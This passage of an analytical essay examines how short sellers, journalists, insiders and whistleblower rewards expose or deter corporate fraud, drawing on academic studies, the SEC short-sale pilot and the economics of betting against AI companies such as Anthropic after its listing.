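Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known activist short sellers, closed in January 2025, but Vinson & Elkins' *When Short Sellers Attack* counts 151 campaigns against American companies that year, up from 122 in 2024. The number had fallen steadily between 2019 and 2023. Individual firms are fragile, but new ones can enter easily because a campaign needs only good research and someone willing to fund the trade.

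Hunterbrook has tried to make the income steadier by pairing a newsroom with a trading fund. The fund can profit by trading on a story, even if rivals copy it and nobody buys a subscription. But the fund has little reason to pay for an investigation that won't move a share price, and readers have to trust a publisher that gains when they act on its articles. In the Wirecard case, German authorities opened an investigation merely on the suspicion that a journalist had tipped off traders.

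### Claims that nobody can short

Short sellers can make money from exposing a false claim only if they can bet on something whose price will fall when the truth comes out. Private companies have no listed shares to borrow, and universities and charities have no shares at all.

Small listed companies can be almost as hard to bet against. If the founders own most of the shares and never lend them, a short seller may find only a few thousand to borrow, at a high fee. Buying the shares back is risky too, because when few shares trade, the short seller's own purchases raise the price.

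Many false claims also make no difference to a company's value. If a supermarket lies about how it treats its chickens, and its customers keep shopping there after the lie is exposed, its share price probably won't fall. Investors may also guess the truth early, so the price falls before the proof is published.

### Betting against AI companies

A listed company that overstates its AI is a good target for a short seller. For example, a software company might claim that AI processes its customers' invoices when hundreds of clerks do most of the work. A short seller could interview former employees and send in test invoices. Publishing the findings would probably lower the share price, because a business that has to hire more clerks for every new customer is worth much less than one that runs on software.

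Betting against a developer is harder while it is still private, as OpenAI appears to be. An investor who doubts a private developer's claims can short its listed suppliers, such as chip makers, but those suppliers have other customers. If one developer accounts for 10% of a chip maker's value, a report that wipes out a fifth of that portion lowers the chip maker's share price by only 2%.

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million of them at $83, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares sold were only about 7% of the total. Most existing holders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and larger holders for up to a year, though they can sell some shares sooner.

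The fund manager Dan Niles tried to short Anthropic's shares on the first day, when they were up about 30%, and again the next morning. He found none to borrow either time, he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*. If he had shorted them on the first day, he would have been up about 18% by the end of the second. Niles thought the shares were too expensive and wasn't accusing Anthropic of a false claim, but someone with proof of one would also have found no shares to borrow. The shortage seems to have eased since, as short interest, the number of shares sold short, was rising by late November, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

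Traders can bet on a fall without borrowing shares, sometimes even when the company is private. Before Anthropic listed, a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid tracked its share price and let traders bet in either direction, according to UA.News' *Crypto traders value Anthropic 5% below first Nasdaq close*. The platform capped all open positions in the contract at $400 million.

Several fund companies also planned to launch inverse funds on 23 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Wave Of Anthropic ETFs Is Coming*. Some aim to gain 2% on a day when Anthropic's shares fall 1%. These funds suit a bet of a day or two much better than a long campaign. If the shares rise from $100 to $110 and drop back to $100 the next day, such a fund loses 20% and then gains about 18%, so it ends more than 5% down even though the share price hasn't changed.

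The listing also gives short sellers more to check. Anthropic has published accounts showing revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. It has also disclosed commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If a short seller found that the revenue was overstated, the shares would surely fall.

A short seller would earn less from exposing a false claim about safety, unless the company then lost customers or faced a ban or a large lawsuit. Suppose a short seller proves that Anthropic misreported a safety test, and the shares fall by 1%. At the offer price, shareholders would lose about $11 billion, but a short seller with a $5 million position would earn $50,000. To recover the $350,000 of research and legal costs in the earlier example, the short seller would need a $35 million position, before any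 borrowing fee. Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading. A rise of that size would lose the short seller about $3 million on the $35 million position.

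## How many corporate frauds do short sellers, journalists and insiders find?

Short sellers and journalists were right about Wirecard when its auditor was wrong, but one case can't show how often that happens. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) identifies who revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The companies' managers or directors disclosed 64. Of the other 152, employees revealed 17%, short sellers 14.5% and the media 13%.

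These figures date from October 2009, about a year before the study appeared in the *Journal of Finance*. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues had credited employees with finding 19% of the frauds and the media with 14%, so a gap of a point or two between groups means little.

### Who revealed each fraud

The economists started from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had filed against companies. American law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is likely to lead to one. But many of the suits have no merit. The economists dropped foreign companies and those with less than $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million, and a few special categories. They also removed 14 cases in which the company seemed to have had unforeseeable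 bad luck.

All 216 frauds remain allegations. Companies settle these suits before a verdict, partly because directors' insurance doesn't cover managers if a court finds fraud.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who had first brought the fraud to light. A law student and at least one of the economists coded every case separately, and a year later the economists coded them all again without looking at their earlier answers. Their conclusions sometimes differ from the popular story. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which raised the alarm before Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. On average, share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around the revelation, which suggests that the economists usually picked the right moment.

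Short sellers were the hardest to count, because many never go public. The economists therefore credited them with exposing a fraud if short interest in the three months before the revelation averaged more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. The economists had first credited 10 of the 17 extra cases to the company itself.

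| Revealed by | Cases before the short-interest test | Cases after it | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 24 | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 22 | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
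| SEC | 10 | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 9 | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Total | 142 | 152 | 100% | 100% |

A jump in short positions shows that some investors expected bad news, but not that they made the fraud public. They may have heard a rumour that the company was about to confess. The 22 cases are therefore a generous count of the frauds that short sellers exposed. A strict count would include only the 5 in which a short seller openly made the accusation.

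Auditors, the SEC and industry regulators, whose job is to check, together revealed only 46 of the 152 frauds, a poor result at 30%. Adversarial rewards don't account for most of the rest. Even on the generous count, short sellers found 22. Law firms, which earn a share of any settlement, found 5, and about five of the employees had filed qui tam suits. Together, these groups account for roughly a fifth of the total. Most of the others who revealed frauds were salaried analysts and journalists, regulators in other fields who came across the fraud in their ordinary work, and employees with no prospect of a reward.

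The last column weights each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, with the largest amounts capped. The media's share rises to almost a quarter, presumably because a newspaper gains little from exposing an accounting trick at a company few readers have heard of. Reporters would look into an AI developer as famous as OpenAI anyway, but probably not a company that sells an unreliable model to a few hospitals.

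### What the revealers gained and lost

Most people who revealed a fraud gained little from it. Half of the 16 auditors who did so lost the client within months, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where the fraud came out some other way. In nearly all cases, the company had ended the relationship. The auditors who revealed frauds also didn't win measurably more new clients.

Half of the analysts who exposed frauds already had a star ranking from the magazine *Institutional Investor*, compared with a tenth of the other analysts who followed the same companies. Those who exposed frauds were no more likely to be promoted afterwards, though there was some evidence that they kept their rankings for longer.

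Journalists did a little better. The economists followed 17 of them, along with 154 colleagues who had held similar jobs at the same publications. Over three years, 6% of the 17 moved to a worse job, compared with 26% of their colleagues. The promotion rates were almost the same, so a big story apparently protected journalists' careers more than it advanced them. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* published ten of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers revealed, so it's unclear whether a reporter on a small paper could have published the same story or benefited as much from it.

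Employees suffered the most for exposing fraud. More than a third of those who spoke up hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. An engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, whose story put him on the cover of *Time*, said he wouldn't do it again. These figures cover only employees who chose to speak, and those who kept quiet probably expected even worse.

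Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried several ways to get paid for his evidence about the company. He began betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider trading rules. A short seller took his information and paid him nothing. A newspaper refused to pay, the government wouldn't hire him as a consultant, and a law firm gave him only a small consulting contract. He couldn't find another job, left his home town, and reported threats and a break-in.

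Employees who could file a qui tam suit could be paid for their information, because the government gives a successful relator 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Three such suits in the sample had ended in a payment, with rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waits of five to ten years.

### Do rewards bring out insiders?

Qui tam suits are possible only when a company has defrauded the government. American healthcare companies receive much of their revenue from public programmes, so their employees are more likely to be able to bring such suits. If the prospect of money persuades employees to talk, they should reveal a larger share of frauds in healthcare than in other industries.

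Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. Several of the healthcare whistleblowers had filed qui tam suits, including employees of Apria Healthcare, Columbia/HCA and Quorum. The HealthSouth vice-president who talked had not filed one. He was trying to limit his own legal liability, and received a 27-month sentence.

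The economists tested two other explanations. Workers in regulated industries might feel more strongly about wrongdoing, and healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that ordinary staff see more of what executives do. Neither explained the gap. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, since it often consists of false bills that many people handle. The result held after controlling for the characteristics of the fraud, but such controls are of little use with only seven cases. If someone other than an employee had exposed three of the seven, the employees' share would have been 24%.

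Large rewards might also tempt employees to make baseless accusations, but weak lawsuits were no more common against healthcare companies than against others. Of the 30 healthcare suits, 13 (43%) failed the economists' tests for a serious case, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. The lower rate could be chance, because there were so few healthcare suits. These were also shareholders' suits, so they wouldn't include a baseless qui tam complaint that never moved the share price.

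Dyck and colleagues also estimated how much an actor's incentives affected the chance of revealing a fraud. A financial reward raised it by 23 percentage points and a career incentive by 11.5. The 23-point figure isn't quite independent evidence, because the actors with a financial reward were short sellers and healthcare employees, who already stand out in the simple counts. Lacking inside information lowered the chance by 15 points, but this effect faded when the estimate gave more weight to larger frauds, which suggests that someone will pay to investigate a fraud if it is large enough.

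Protecting insiders' jobs seems to have done less than paying them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at listed companies, yet employees' share of revelations fell from 18% before the Act to 13% after it. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, after the Act tightened their duties and the fall of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed them that missing a fraud could destroy their firm. Only 38 of the frauds came after the Act, and too many things changed at once to tell which of them mattered.

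### Short positions before the news

Short sellers' trades are also evidence of what they suspected. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts and measured abnormal short interest, meaning short selling beyond the expected amount. It rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, particularly where the misconduct was severe. Where there was more short selling, the misconduct was also discovered sooner and the false earnings inflated share prices less, so investors who bought in the meantime overpaid by less.

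The test in the previous study could miss a rise that slow, because it compared the last three months with the year before, which would already include part of the rise. The generous count of 22 may therefore leave out some frauds that short sellers had spotted well in advance.

Short interest can rise before a scandal and still be an unreliable sign of misreporting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are misreporting, and short interest is unusually high at 50 of them and at a tenth of the 900 honest companies. Then 90 of the 140 companies with unusually high short interest, or 64%, would be honest. Some of those 90 would be false alarms only about misreporting, because investors also sell short when they think honest accounts don't justify a high share price.

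Even so, a regulator that examined those 140 companies would find misreporting at 36% of them, compared with 10% of companies picked at random. Such a signal would be a good reason to look at a company's books, but BaFin treated the same kind of signal about Wirecard as a reason for its ban.

### Frauds that nobody finds

The fall of Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how many corporate frauds stay hidden. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for more frauds like Enron's. A fraud already under way at one of these companies was therefore much more likely to come out than the same fraud elsewhere.

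Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this difference to estimate what share of frauds comes to light in normal times. The reasoning begins with a simple identity:

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is caught

The economists assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated no more than other companies before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny then exposed every fraud among them. On those assumptions, the share of Andersen's clients caught equals the true share of companies committing fraud. The normal chance of detection is then the share of other companies caught, divided by this figure.

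They used four definitions of misconduct and counted cases that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The case counts below are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
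| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

For restatements, 4.9% divided by 14.4% gives 34%. The economists trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounts but not, for example, a price-fixing agreement. Their best estimate, which combines those two rows, is that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

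In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by a detection rate of 0.33 gives about 10%, so roughly one large listed company in ten was committing fraud at any time, with a range of 7% to 14%. Using the 47% detection rate in the third row, which comes from securities fraud itself, would give only about 7%. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that a quarter of frauds are detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud.

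The evidence supports the first assumption, even though Andersen is remembered as a bad auditor. On eight measures of actual or likely misreporting from 1998 to 2000, its clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. If Andersen's clients had simply been less honest, the gap would probably have lasted.

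The second assumption is surely false, because no scrutiny finds everything. This makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low, which is why Dyck and colleagues call it a lower bound. But the estimate could also be too high. An auditor who takes over from a disgraced firm may insist on restating accounts that were merely debatable, to avoid blame for the predecessor's judgement. Those restatements would look like newly exposed misconduct. The numbers are also small. If two of the seven frauds in the first row had stayed hidden, the estimate there would be 41% instead of 29%.

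To estimate the cost of fraud, the economists assume, based on earlier research, that a detected fraud destroys 25% of a company's share value and an undetected one 11%. With a third of frauds detected, the average loss is about 16%. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, the yearly loss comes to 1.6% of the value of all listed American companies, or $254 billion in 2004. Complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies an estimated $19.9 billion a year. On these figures, the Act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%.

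### What the counts leave out

If only a third of frauds come to light, the first table covers only that third, and the hidden frauds may be different. When only two executives know about a fraud and they forge documents good enough for the auditor, employees may never have anything to report and short sellers may never notice anything wrong. Nobody knows who would be best at finding frauds like that.

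The sample is also biased towards short sellers. It contains only large listed companies whose shares fell far enough to attract a lawsuit, and frauds at such companies earn short sellers the most. It includes no private companies. Short sellers therefore probably find well under 14.5% of all corporate frauds.

The data undercount the frauds that auditors stop. Suppose the auditor in the first section investigates the doubtful invoice and refuses to sign until the company corrects its accounts. The published figures are then accurate, the share price doesn't collapse and no shareholder sues, so the fraud never appears in the data. Activist short sellers' successes are much easier to count, because they have to expose a fraud publicly to profit from it. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see frauds that someone caught early or that fear of detection prevented. They think boards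 of directors in particular stop far more fraud than the data show.

The study also credits each fraud to a single actor, even when several helped expose it. It covers only American companies, but Wirecard illustrates the problem. Under the study's rules, a newspaper gets the credit only if its story names no other source, so the credit for Wirecard would probably go to the insider who leaked the documents rather than to the *Financial Times*. If short interest had jumped enough beforehand, the short sellers would get the credit instead. KPMG, which asked for the bank records, would get none. Yet the fraud might have lasted much longer if any one of them had not acted.

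The table also gives full credit to whoever exposed a fraud first, even if someone else would soon have found it. If a short seller exposes a fraud in January that the auditor would have found in March, the short seller has sped up discovery by only two months. The table doesn't distinguish this from a case where the short seller deserves full credit because nobody else would ever have found the fraud. Karpoff and Lou found that more short selling is associated with earlier discovery. This suggests that short sellers speed up discovery, but they may also prefer frauds that are already close to collapse. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare companies that are easy to sell short with similar companies that are not.

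## Does the threat of short selling make companies report more honestly?

As well as exposing false accounts, short sellers might deter managers from publishing them. Deterrence could matter more than detection, because it would reach companies that no short seller investigates. Between 2005 and 2007 the SEC ran an experiment that made some companies easier to sell short than others, which seemed to offer a fair way to measure this deterrent effect.

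### The experiment

In 1938 the SEC adopted a rule meant to stop short sellers from making market declines worse. The New York Stock Exchange's version, the uptick rule, banned short sales at a price below that of the last trade. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a share that last traded at $28.05. The highest price a buyer is now offering is $28, and the lowest a seller will accept is $28.05. An ordinary shareholder can sell immediately at $28, but a short seller can't, because that is below the last price. The exchange treats the short seller's order as an offer to sell at $28.05, and the short seller has to wait until somebody pays that.

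The Nasdaq exchange had a similar but weaker rule. Researchers call both rules price tests.

In July 2004 the SEC announced that it would suspend the price tests for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. It ranked the shares by trading volume within each exchange and picked every third one, as the textbook chapter *Natural experiments revisited* explains. After some exclusions, this left 986 pilot companies and roughly 2,000 controls. The suspension began on 2 May 2005. In July 2007 the SEC abolished the price tests for all companies.

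This looked like a clean trial because no company could choose to join, and an honest company was as likely to be picked as a dishonest one. The two groups should have differed only by chance at the start, so researchers could attribute any large later gap to the price tests. The SEC wanted to learn about trading, for instance whether prices became more volatile. Other researchers soon used the experiment to study how companies behaved.

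### Less manipulation at the pilot companies?

The best-known study of honest reporting, *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016), examined whether managers of the pilot companies manipulated their earnings less. It measured manipulation through accruals, the part of a company's earnings that has not arrived as cash. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the December accounts include the profit before the cash arrives. Most accruals are legitimate, but a manager can raise them to inflate earnings by counting doubtful sales or assuming that every customer will pay.

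To estimate the suspicious part, researchers first predict a normal level of accruals from a company's sales growth and its property and equipment, based on other companies in the same industry and year. They call the rest discretionary accruals:

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − normal accruals

All three are shares of the company's assets in the previous year. Suppose a company that had $1 billion of assets the previous year reports earnings of $80 million but took in $50 million of cash from its operations. Its accruals are $30 million, or 3% of assets. If the normal level is 1%, its discretionary accruals are 2%. Fang and colleagues then subtracted the discretionary accruals of a similarly profitable company in the same industry. If that company's figure is 0.5%, the final measure is 1.5%.

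During the experiment, this measure fell at the pilot companies by 1% of assets relative to the controls. For the company in the example, that would reduce its $80 million of earnings by $10 million. Fang and colleagues also found that pilot companies became less likely to narrowly beat their earnings targets, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures slightly. When the experiment ended, both measures returned to their earlier levels. After the experiment began, pilot companies were also more likely than controls to be caught for frauds they had started before it.

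The reversal seems to confirm that the price tests caused the change, but it is also a little odd. After July 2007 the pilot companies were still free of price tests, so their managers had as much to fear from short sellers as before. If fear had kept them honest, they should have stayed honest while the control companies improved. Instead, the gap closed because the pilot companies returned to their earlier reporting practices. Perhaps short sellers had concentrated on the pilot companies while those were slightly easier to short, and stopped doing so once the others were just as easy.

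### Hundreds of tests on one experiment

More than 80 papers have used the SEC's experiment to study subjects other than trading, such as innovation and workplace safety. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested by March 2021. The original papers reported statistically significant results for 219 of them, which conventionally means that a result at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the price tests had no effect.

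A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test but soon adds up. If the price tests affected nothing and researchers ran S independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^S

The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five tests and 64% with twenty. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose five teams each study a different outcome of the same experiment, and their p-values (the chance of a result at least that large if there is no real effect) are 0.4%, 2%, 4%, 30% and 70%. The first three are significant at the 5% threshold, but the correction lowers it to 1%, and only the first result meets it. This brings the chance of any false alarm among the five back to about 5%.

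Heath and colleagues mostly used a less strict method that accounts for the tendency of outcomes such as profits and investment to move together. They expressed the result as a minimum t-statistic. A t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate.

| Outcomes tested so far | Minimum t-statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
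| 5 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 2.98 |
| 434 | 3.86 |

Only about a tenth of the results passed. The fall in discretionary accruals had a standard error of 0.4% of assets, so its t-statistic was about 2.5. That is above the usual threshold of 1.96 but below the 3.07 that later papers had to meet. The threshold rose because the first paper on the experiment had already tested 28 outcomes.

Heath and colleagues argue that even a careful study becomes less convincing when other researchers have used the same data, because all these studies measure the effects of the same experiment and policymakers read them together. In 2007 the SEC relied largely on such studies when it decided to abolish the price tests. The order of the statistical tests matters, and ranking them by date favours whoever published first, so the economists also tried an order based on the experiment's purpose, with short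 selling first, then prices, then companies' decisions. Again, only a minority of the results survived.

A stricter bar also rejects some real effects, so a result that fails it isn't necessarily false. Chance alone can't explain all of the 219 significant results either. If none of the effects were real and each team had run a single test, about 22 of the 434 should have been significant. Some of the others are presumably real, and some are probably significant because researchers tried several versions of a test or because journals prefer positive findings. Telling these apart requires checking whether the price tests could have had the claimed effect, and then rerunning the studies.

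### Did short sellers or managers notice?

Suppose a manager would gain $2 million by inflating the company's earnings and lose $20 million if caught. The fraud is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Suspending the price tests could deter this manager by raising the chance from, say, 9% to 11%, but only if short sellers looked harder at the company's accounts or the manager believed they were.

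Short sellers had little reason to look harder, because by 2005 the uptick rule delayed a short sale by minutes at most. Prices moved in steps of one cent, down from 12.5 cents, so a short seller seldom waited long for a slightly higher price. Many shares also traded on markets that didn't apply the price tests, and investors could bet against many larger companies through options. The fund in the earlier example shorted 200,000 shares. If the price fell 10 cents while its orders were waiting, that would cost it $20,000, much less than the $350,000 it budgeted for research and lawyers, which the price tests didn't affect.

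Black and colleagues checked for extra short selling by comparing short interest at pilot and control companies from July 2003 to December 2007. During the experiment, the gap between the groups changed by only 0.04% of the companies' shares, well within the range of chance. The spread of short interest didn't differ either, so short sellers don't seem to have targeted a few pilot companies more heavily. The number of short sales did rise, but short interest didn't, so the extra sales probably came from traders who open and close positions quickly and have little interest in whether a company's accounts are true.

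Share prices barely reacted either. From the day before the SEC named the pilot companies to the day after, their shares fell only 0.1% relative to the controls, which could easily be chance. An earlier study had found a larger drop among small pilot companies in the two weeks before the announcement, when investors didn't yet know which companies the SEC had chosen. Black and colleagues could reproduce some of that drop when they defined "small" by assets, but not when they defined it by market value.

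The remaining explanation, which Fang and colleagues relied on, is that managers might have feared more attacks even if none came. Nobody can observe fear directly, so Black and colleagues looked for complaints. The SEC's proposal to suspend the price tests drew 23 comments from organisations, of which 20 were favourable. The three opponents were the New York Stock Exchange, an association of its traders, and a trading firm. No company outside finance wrote in. By comparison, when American accounting rule-makers proposed in 1993 to make companies count stock options as an expense, they received more than 700 letters of opposition.

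Some evidence points the other way. Heath and colleagues mention a letter to the SEC, cited in another study, which argued that many companies were worried about the effect on their share prices. Fang and colleagues wrote of a "huge backlash from managers and politicians", but according to Black and colleagues, the news stories cited for this came from the 2008 financial crisis, when share prices were collapsing. Managers may well have wanted the price tests back by then, but that is weak evidence of how they felt in 2005.

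The timing also fits poorly with the fear explanation. Managers who were nervous in 2005 should have relaxed by 2007, since no wave of attacks had come. But in all four studies that Black and colleagues examined closely, including the one on accruals, the apparent effects were larger in 2007.

### Running the numbers again

Black and colleagues wrote down their methods before running any regressions, so that they couldn't pick whichever version suited them. They re-estimated the pilot's effect on discretionary accruals using a sample that followed the SEC's own selection rules. They also tried to copy Fang and colleagues' method as closely as the published description allowed. In the table, a minus sign means that pilot companies reduced their discretionary accruals relative to the controls.

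| Version | Companies | Effect (% of assets) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, as published | 1,097 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Closest copy, only companies with data for every year | 1,312 | −0.22 | 0.94 |
| Closest copy, all companies | 2,097 | +0.38 | 0.84 |
| Black and colleagues' method, only companies with data for every year | 1,398 | +0.75 | 0.87 |
| Black and colleagues' method, all companies | 2,099 | +0.29 | 0.79 |

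None of the four new estimates is significant, and three have the wrong sign. Their standard errors are about twice as large as the published one. Black and colleagues obtained these standard errors by drawing companies at random, treating them as if they were the pilot group, and calculating the "effect" of the experiment, 1,000 times for each version. The false effects varied so widely that a fall of 1% of assets would not have been unusual.

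These results don't rule out the fall. The estimate in the last row has a standard error of 0.79, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of 1.3% of assets to a rise of 1.8%, which includes the published result. Discretionary accruals are a poor measure of dishonesty, because the standard formula for normal accruals explains only 10–12% of the variation between companies. In most companies, the "discretionary" part must consist largely of ordinary business that the formula doesn't predict.

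More damagingly, the pilot companies' own discretionary accruals hardly changed during the experiment. The published fall came from changes in the figures for similar companies, which Fang and colleagues had subtracted. In the earlier example, if the matched company's figure rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the measure drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, even though the studied company's own figure has not changed.

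Fang and colleagues matched companies on the previous year's profitability. When Black and colleagues matched them on the current year's, the effect disappeared. They acknowledge that their method is also imperfect, because accruals are part of profits, so a change in accruals also changes which companies get matched. But if companies had really become more honest, the measured effect shouldn't depend so heavily on which company each one is compared with.

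Black and colleagues ran 142 regressions on four measures of accruals, and only four gave a significant effect. All but 23 of the estimates pointed towards less manipulation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The regressions reused much of the same data, so a chance difference between the groups would show up in most of them.

According to Black and colleagues' 2022 draft, Fang and colleagues posted the data and code behind their accruals result and replied in 2019 to an early draft of the criticism. The critics got the published result when they used the same data and code, so it did not come from a calculation error. Some of the 142 regressions also use a method from that reply, after the critics corrected what they considered an error in it. The published re-run covers accruals but not the finding that pilot companies were more likely to be caught for old frauds. That finding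 would be evidence of detection rather than deterrence, and it is hard to explain if short sellers weren't taking larger positions.

Black and colleagues also found little support for the other three studies they re-ran. One had found that auditors charged pilot companies about 5% more, supposedly because they feared lawsuits after short sellers' attacks. Black and colleagues' own method put the difference at about −0.5%, and the closest copy of the original method put it at 1.5%. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The other two studies had reported changes in investment and in chief executives' pay. For each, the closest copy of the original method produced one barely significant result, which did not hold up under other reasonable choices of method.

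Black, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to False Positives*, have since re-examined ten studies of the experiment with a simple method that compares each company with itself over time, and they reproduced none of the main results. When they followed the original methods more closely, they still mostly found no effect. They infer that the original results depended heavily on choices that the papers don't explain. This need not involve bad faith, since a researcher who tries several sensible methods may honestly come to prefer the one that finds an effect.

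Freeing one group of companies from the price tests in the experiment may also have changed how short sellers treated the other group. If so, comparing the groups would miss any effect they shared. *Potential Pilot Problems* (2019) found that when the SEC abolished the tests for everyone in 2007, short sellers became much more aggressive across the whole market, even in shares that had already been free of the tests. But placing aggressive orders is very different from carefully investigating accounts, and the study doesn't show that managers became more honest.

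### Stronger changes, weaker comparisons

The experiment's failure to find deterrence is therefore mostly evidence about price tests. Removing a delay of a few minutes was unlikely to deter a dishonest manager. A better test would use a change that matters to short sellers. *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment* similarly argues for studying new settings in its own field.

Lifting an outright ban on short selling is one such change, because it lets people profit from exposing a company in this way. The supply of shares to borrow also matters, since without it a short seller is stuck like the fund manager who could find no Anthropic shares to borrow. Countries differ greatly in both respects, so researchers can study whether companies report more honestly where short selling is easier. In either case, it is much more believable that the change would affect managers' behaviour than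 it was in the SEC's experiment.

But the comparison is weaker here. A country that allows short selling may also have better courts, stricter auditors and more foreign investors, any of which could make its companies more honest. Even within one country, a regulator that lifts a ban in stages may start with the largest and most heavily traded companies, which analysts and journalists already watch closely. And shares are often easy to borrow because large institutions own them, and those institutions may monitor management themselves.

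Researchers have met this problem when studying a related question, whether limits on short selling make share prices more likely to collapse suddenly. Some compared countries, and others used rule changes in mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the Cato Institute's *Short-Sale Constraints and Stock Price Crash Risk*, these studies reached no consensus because institutions, investor protection and law enforcement differ so much from place to place. The paper used the SEC's experiment to avoid these differences, but this again raises the problem that the experiment barely changed short selling.

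The evidence that short sellers detect fraud is much firmer than the evidence that they deter it. Researchers can name frauds that short sellers exposed, and see short positions growing for more than a year before the public learned of the misconduct. A fraud that a manager decided not to commit leaves no such record, so researchers can only detect deterrence by comparing groups of companies, and an effect large enough to matter could still be very small.

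By the estimates in the previous section, cutting the share of large American companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would save investors about $25 billion a year. Suppose suspending the price tests had caused that reduction at the 986 pilot companies, while the share among the 2,000 controls stayed at 10%. Even if researchers had known about every fraud, they couldn't have distinguished this effect from luck, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about four out of ten such experiments. Only about a third of frauds come to light, so a deterrent effect would have had to be even larger for researchers to detect it.

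## Do cash rewards for whistleblowers uncover more fraud?

A short seller often has to work out from the outside what a company's own accountant already knows. Two American schemes pay insiders like the accountant to expose fraud. One lets private people sue on the government's behalf, and the other pays people whose tips lead to penalties from the SEC. The evidence suggests that such rewards uncover more fraud, though it is stronger for the lawsuits than for the tips.

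### Suing for the government

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or who knowingly avoids paying money they owe the government. A qui tam suit under the Act has four steps:

1. The relator files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret even from the company, and gives the evidence to the government.
2. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If it does, it takes over the case and may settle it or drop it.
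3. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone.
4. If the suit succeeds, the company pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the relator takes a share.

The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government joined the lawsuit and 25–30% if it didn't, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025). The whistleblower can also recover legal costs.

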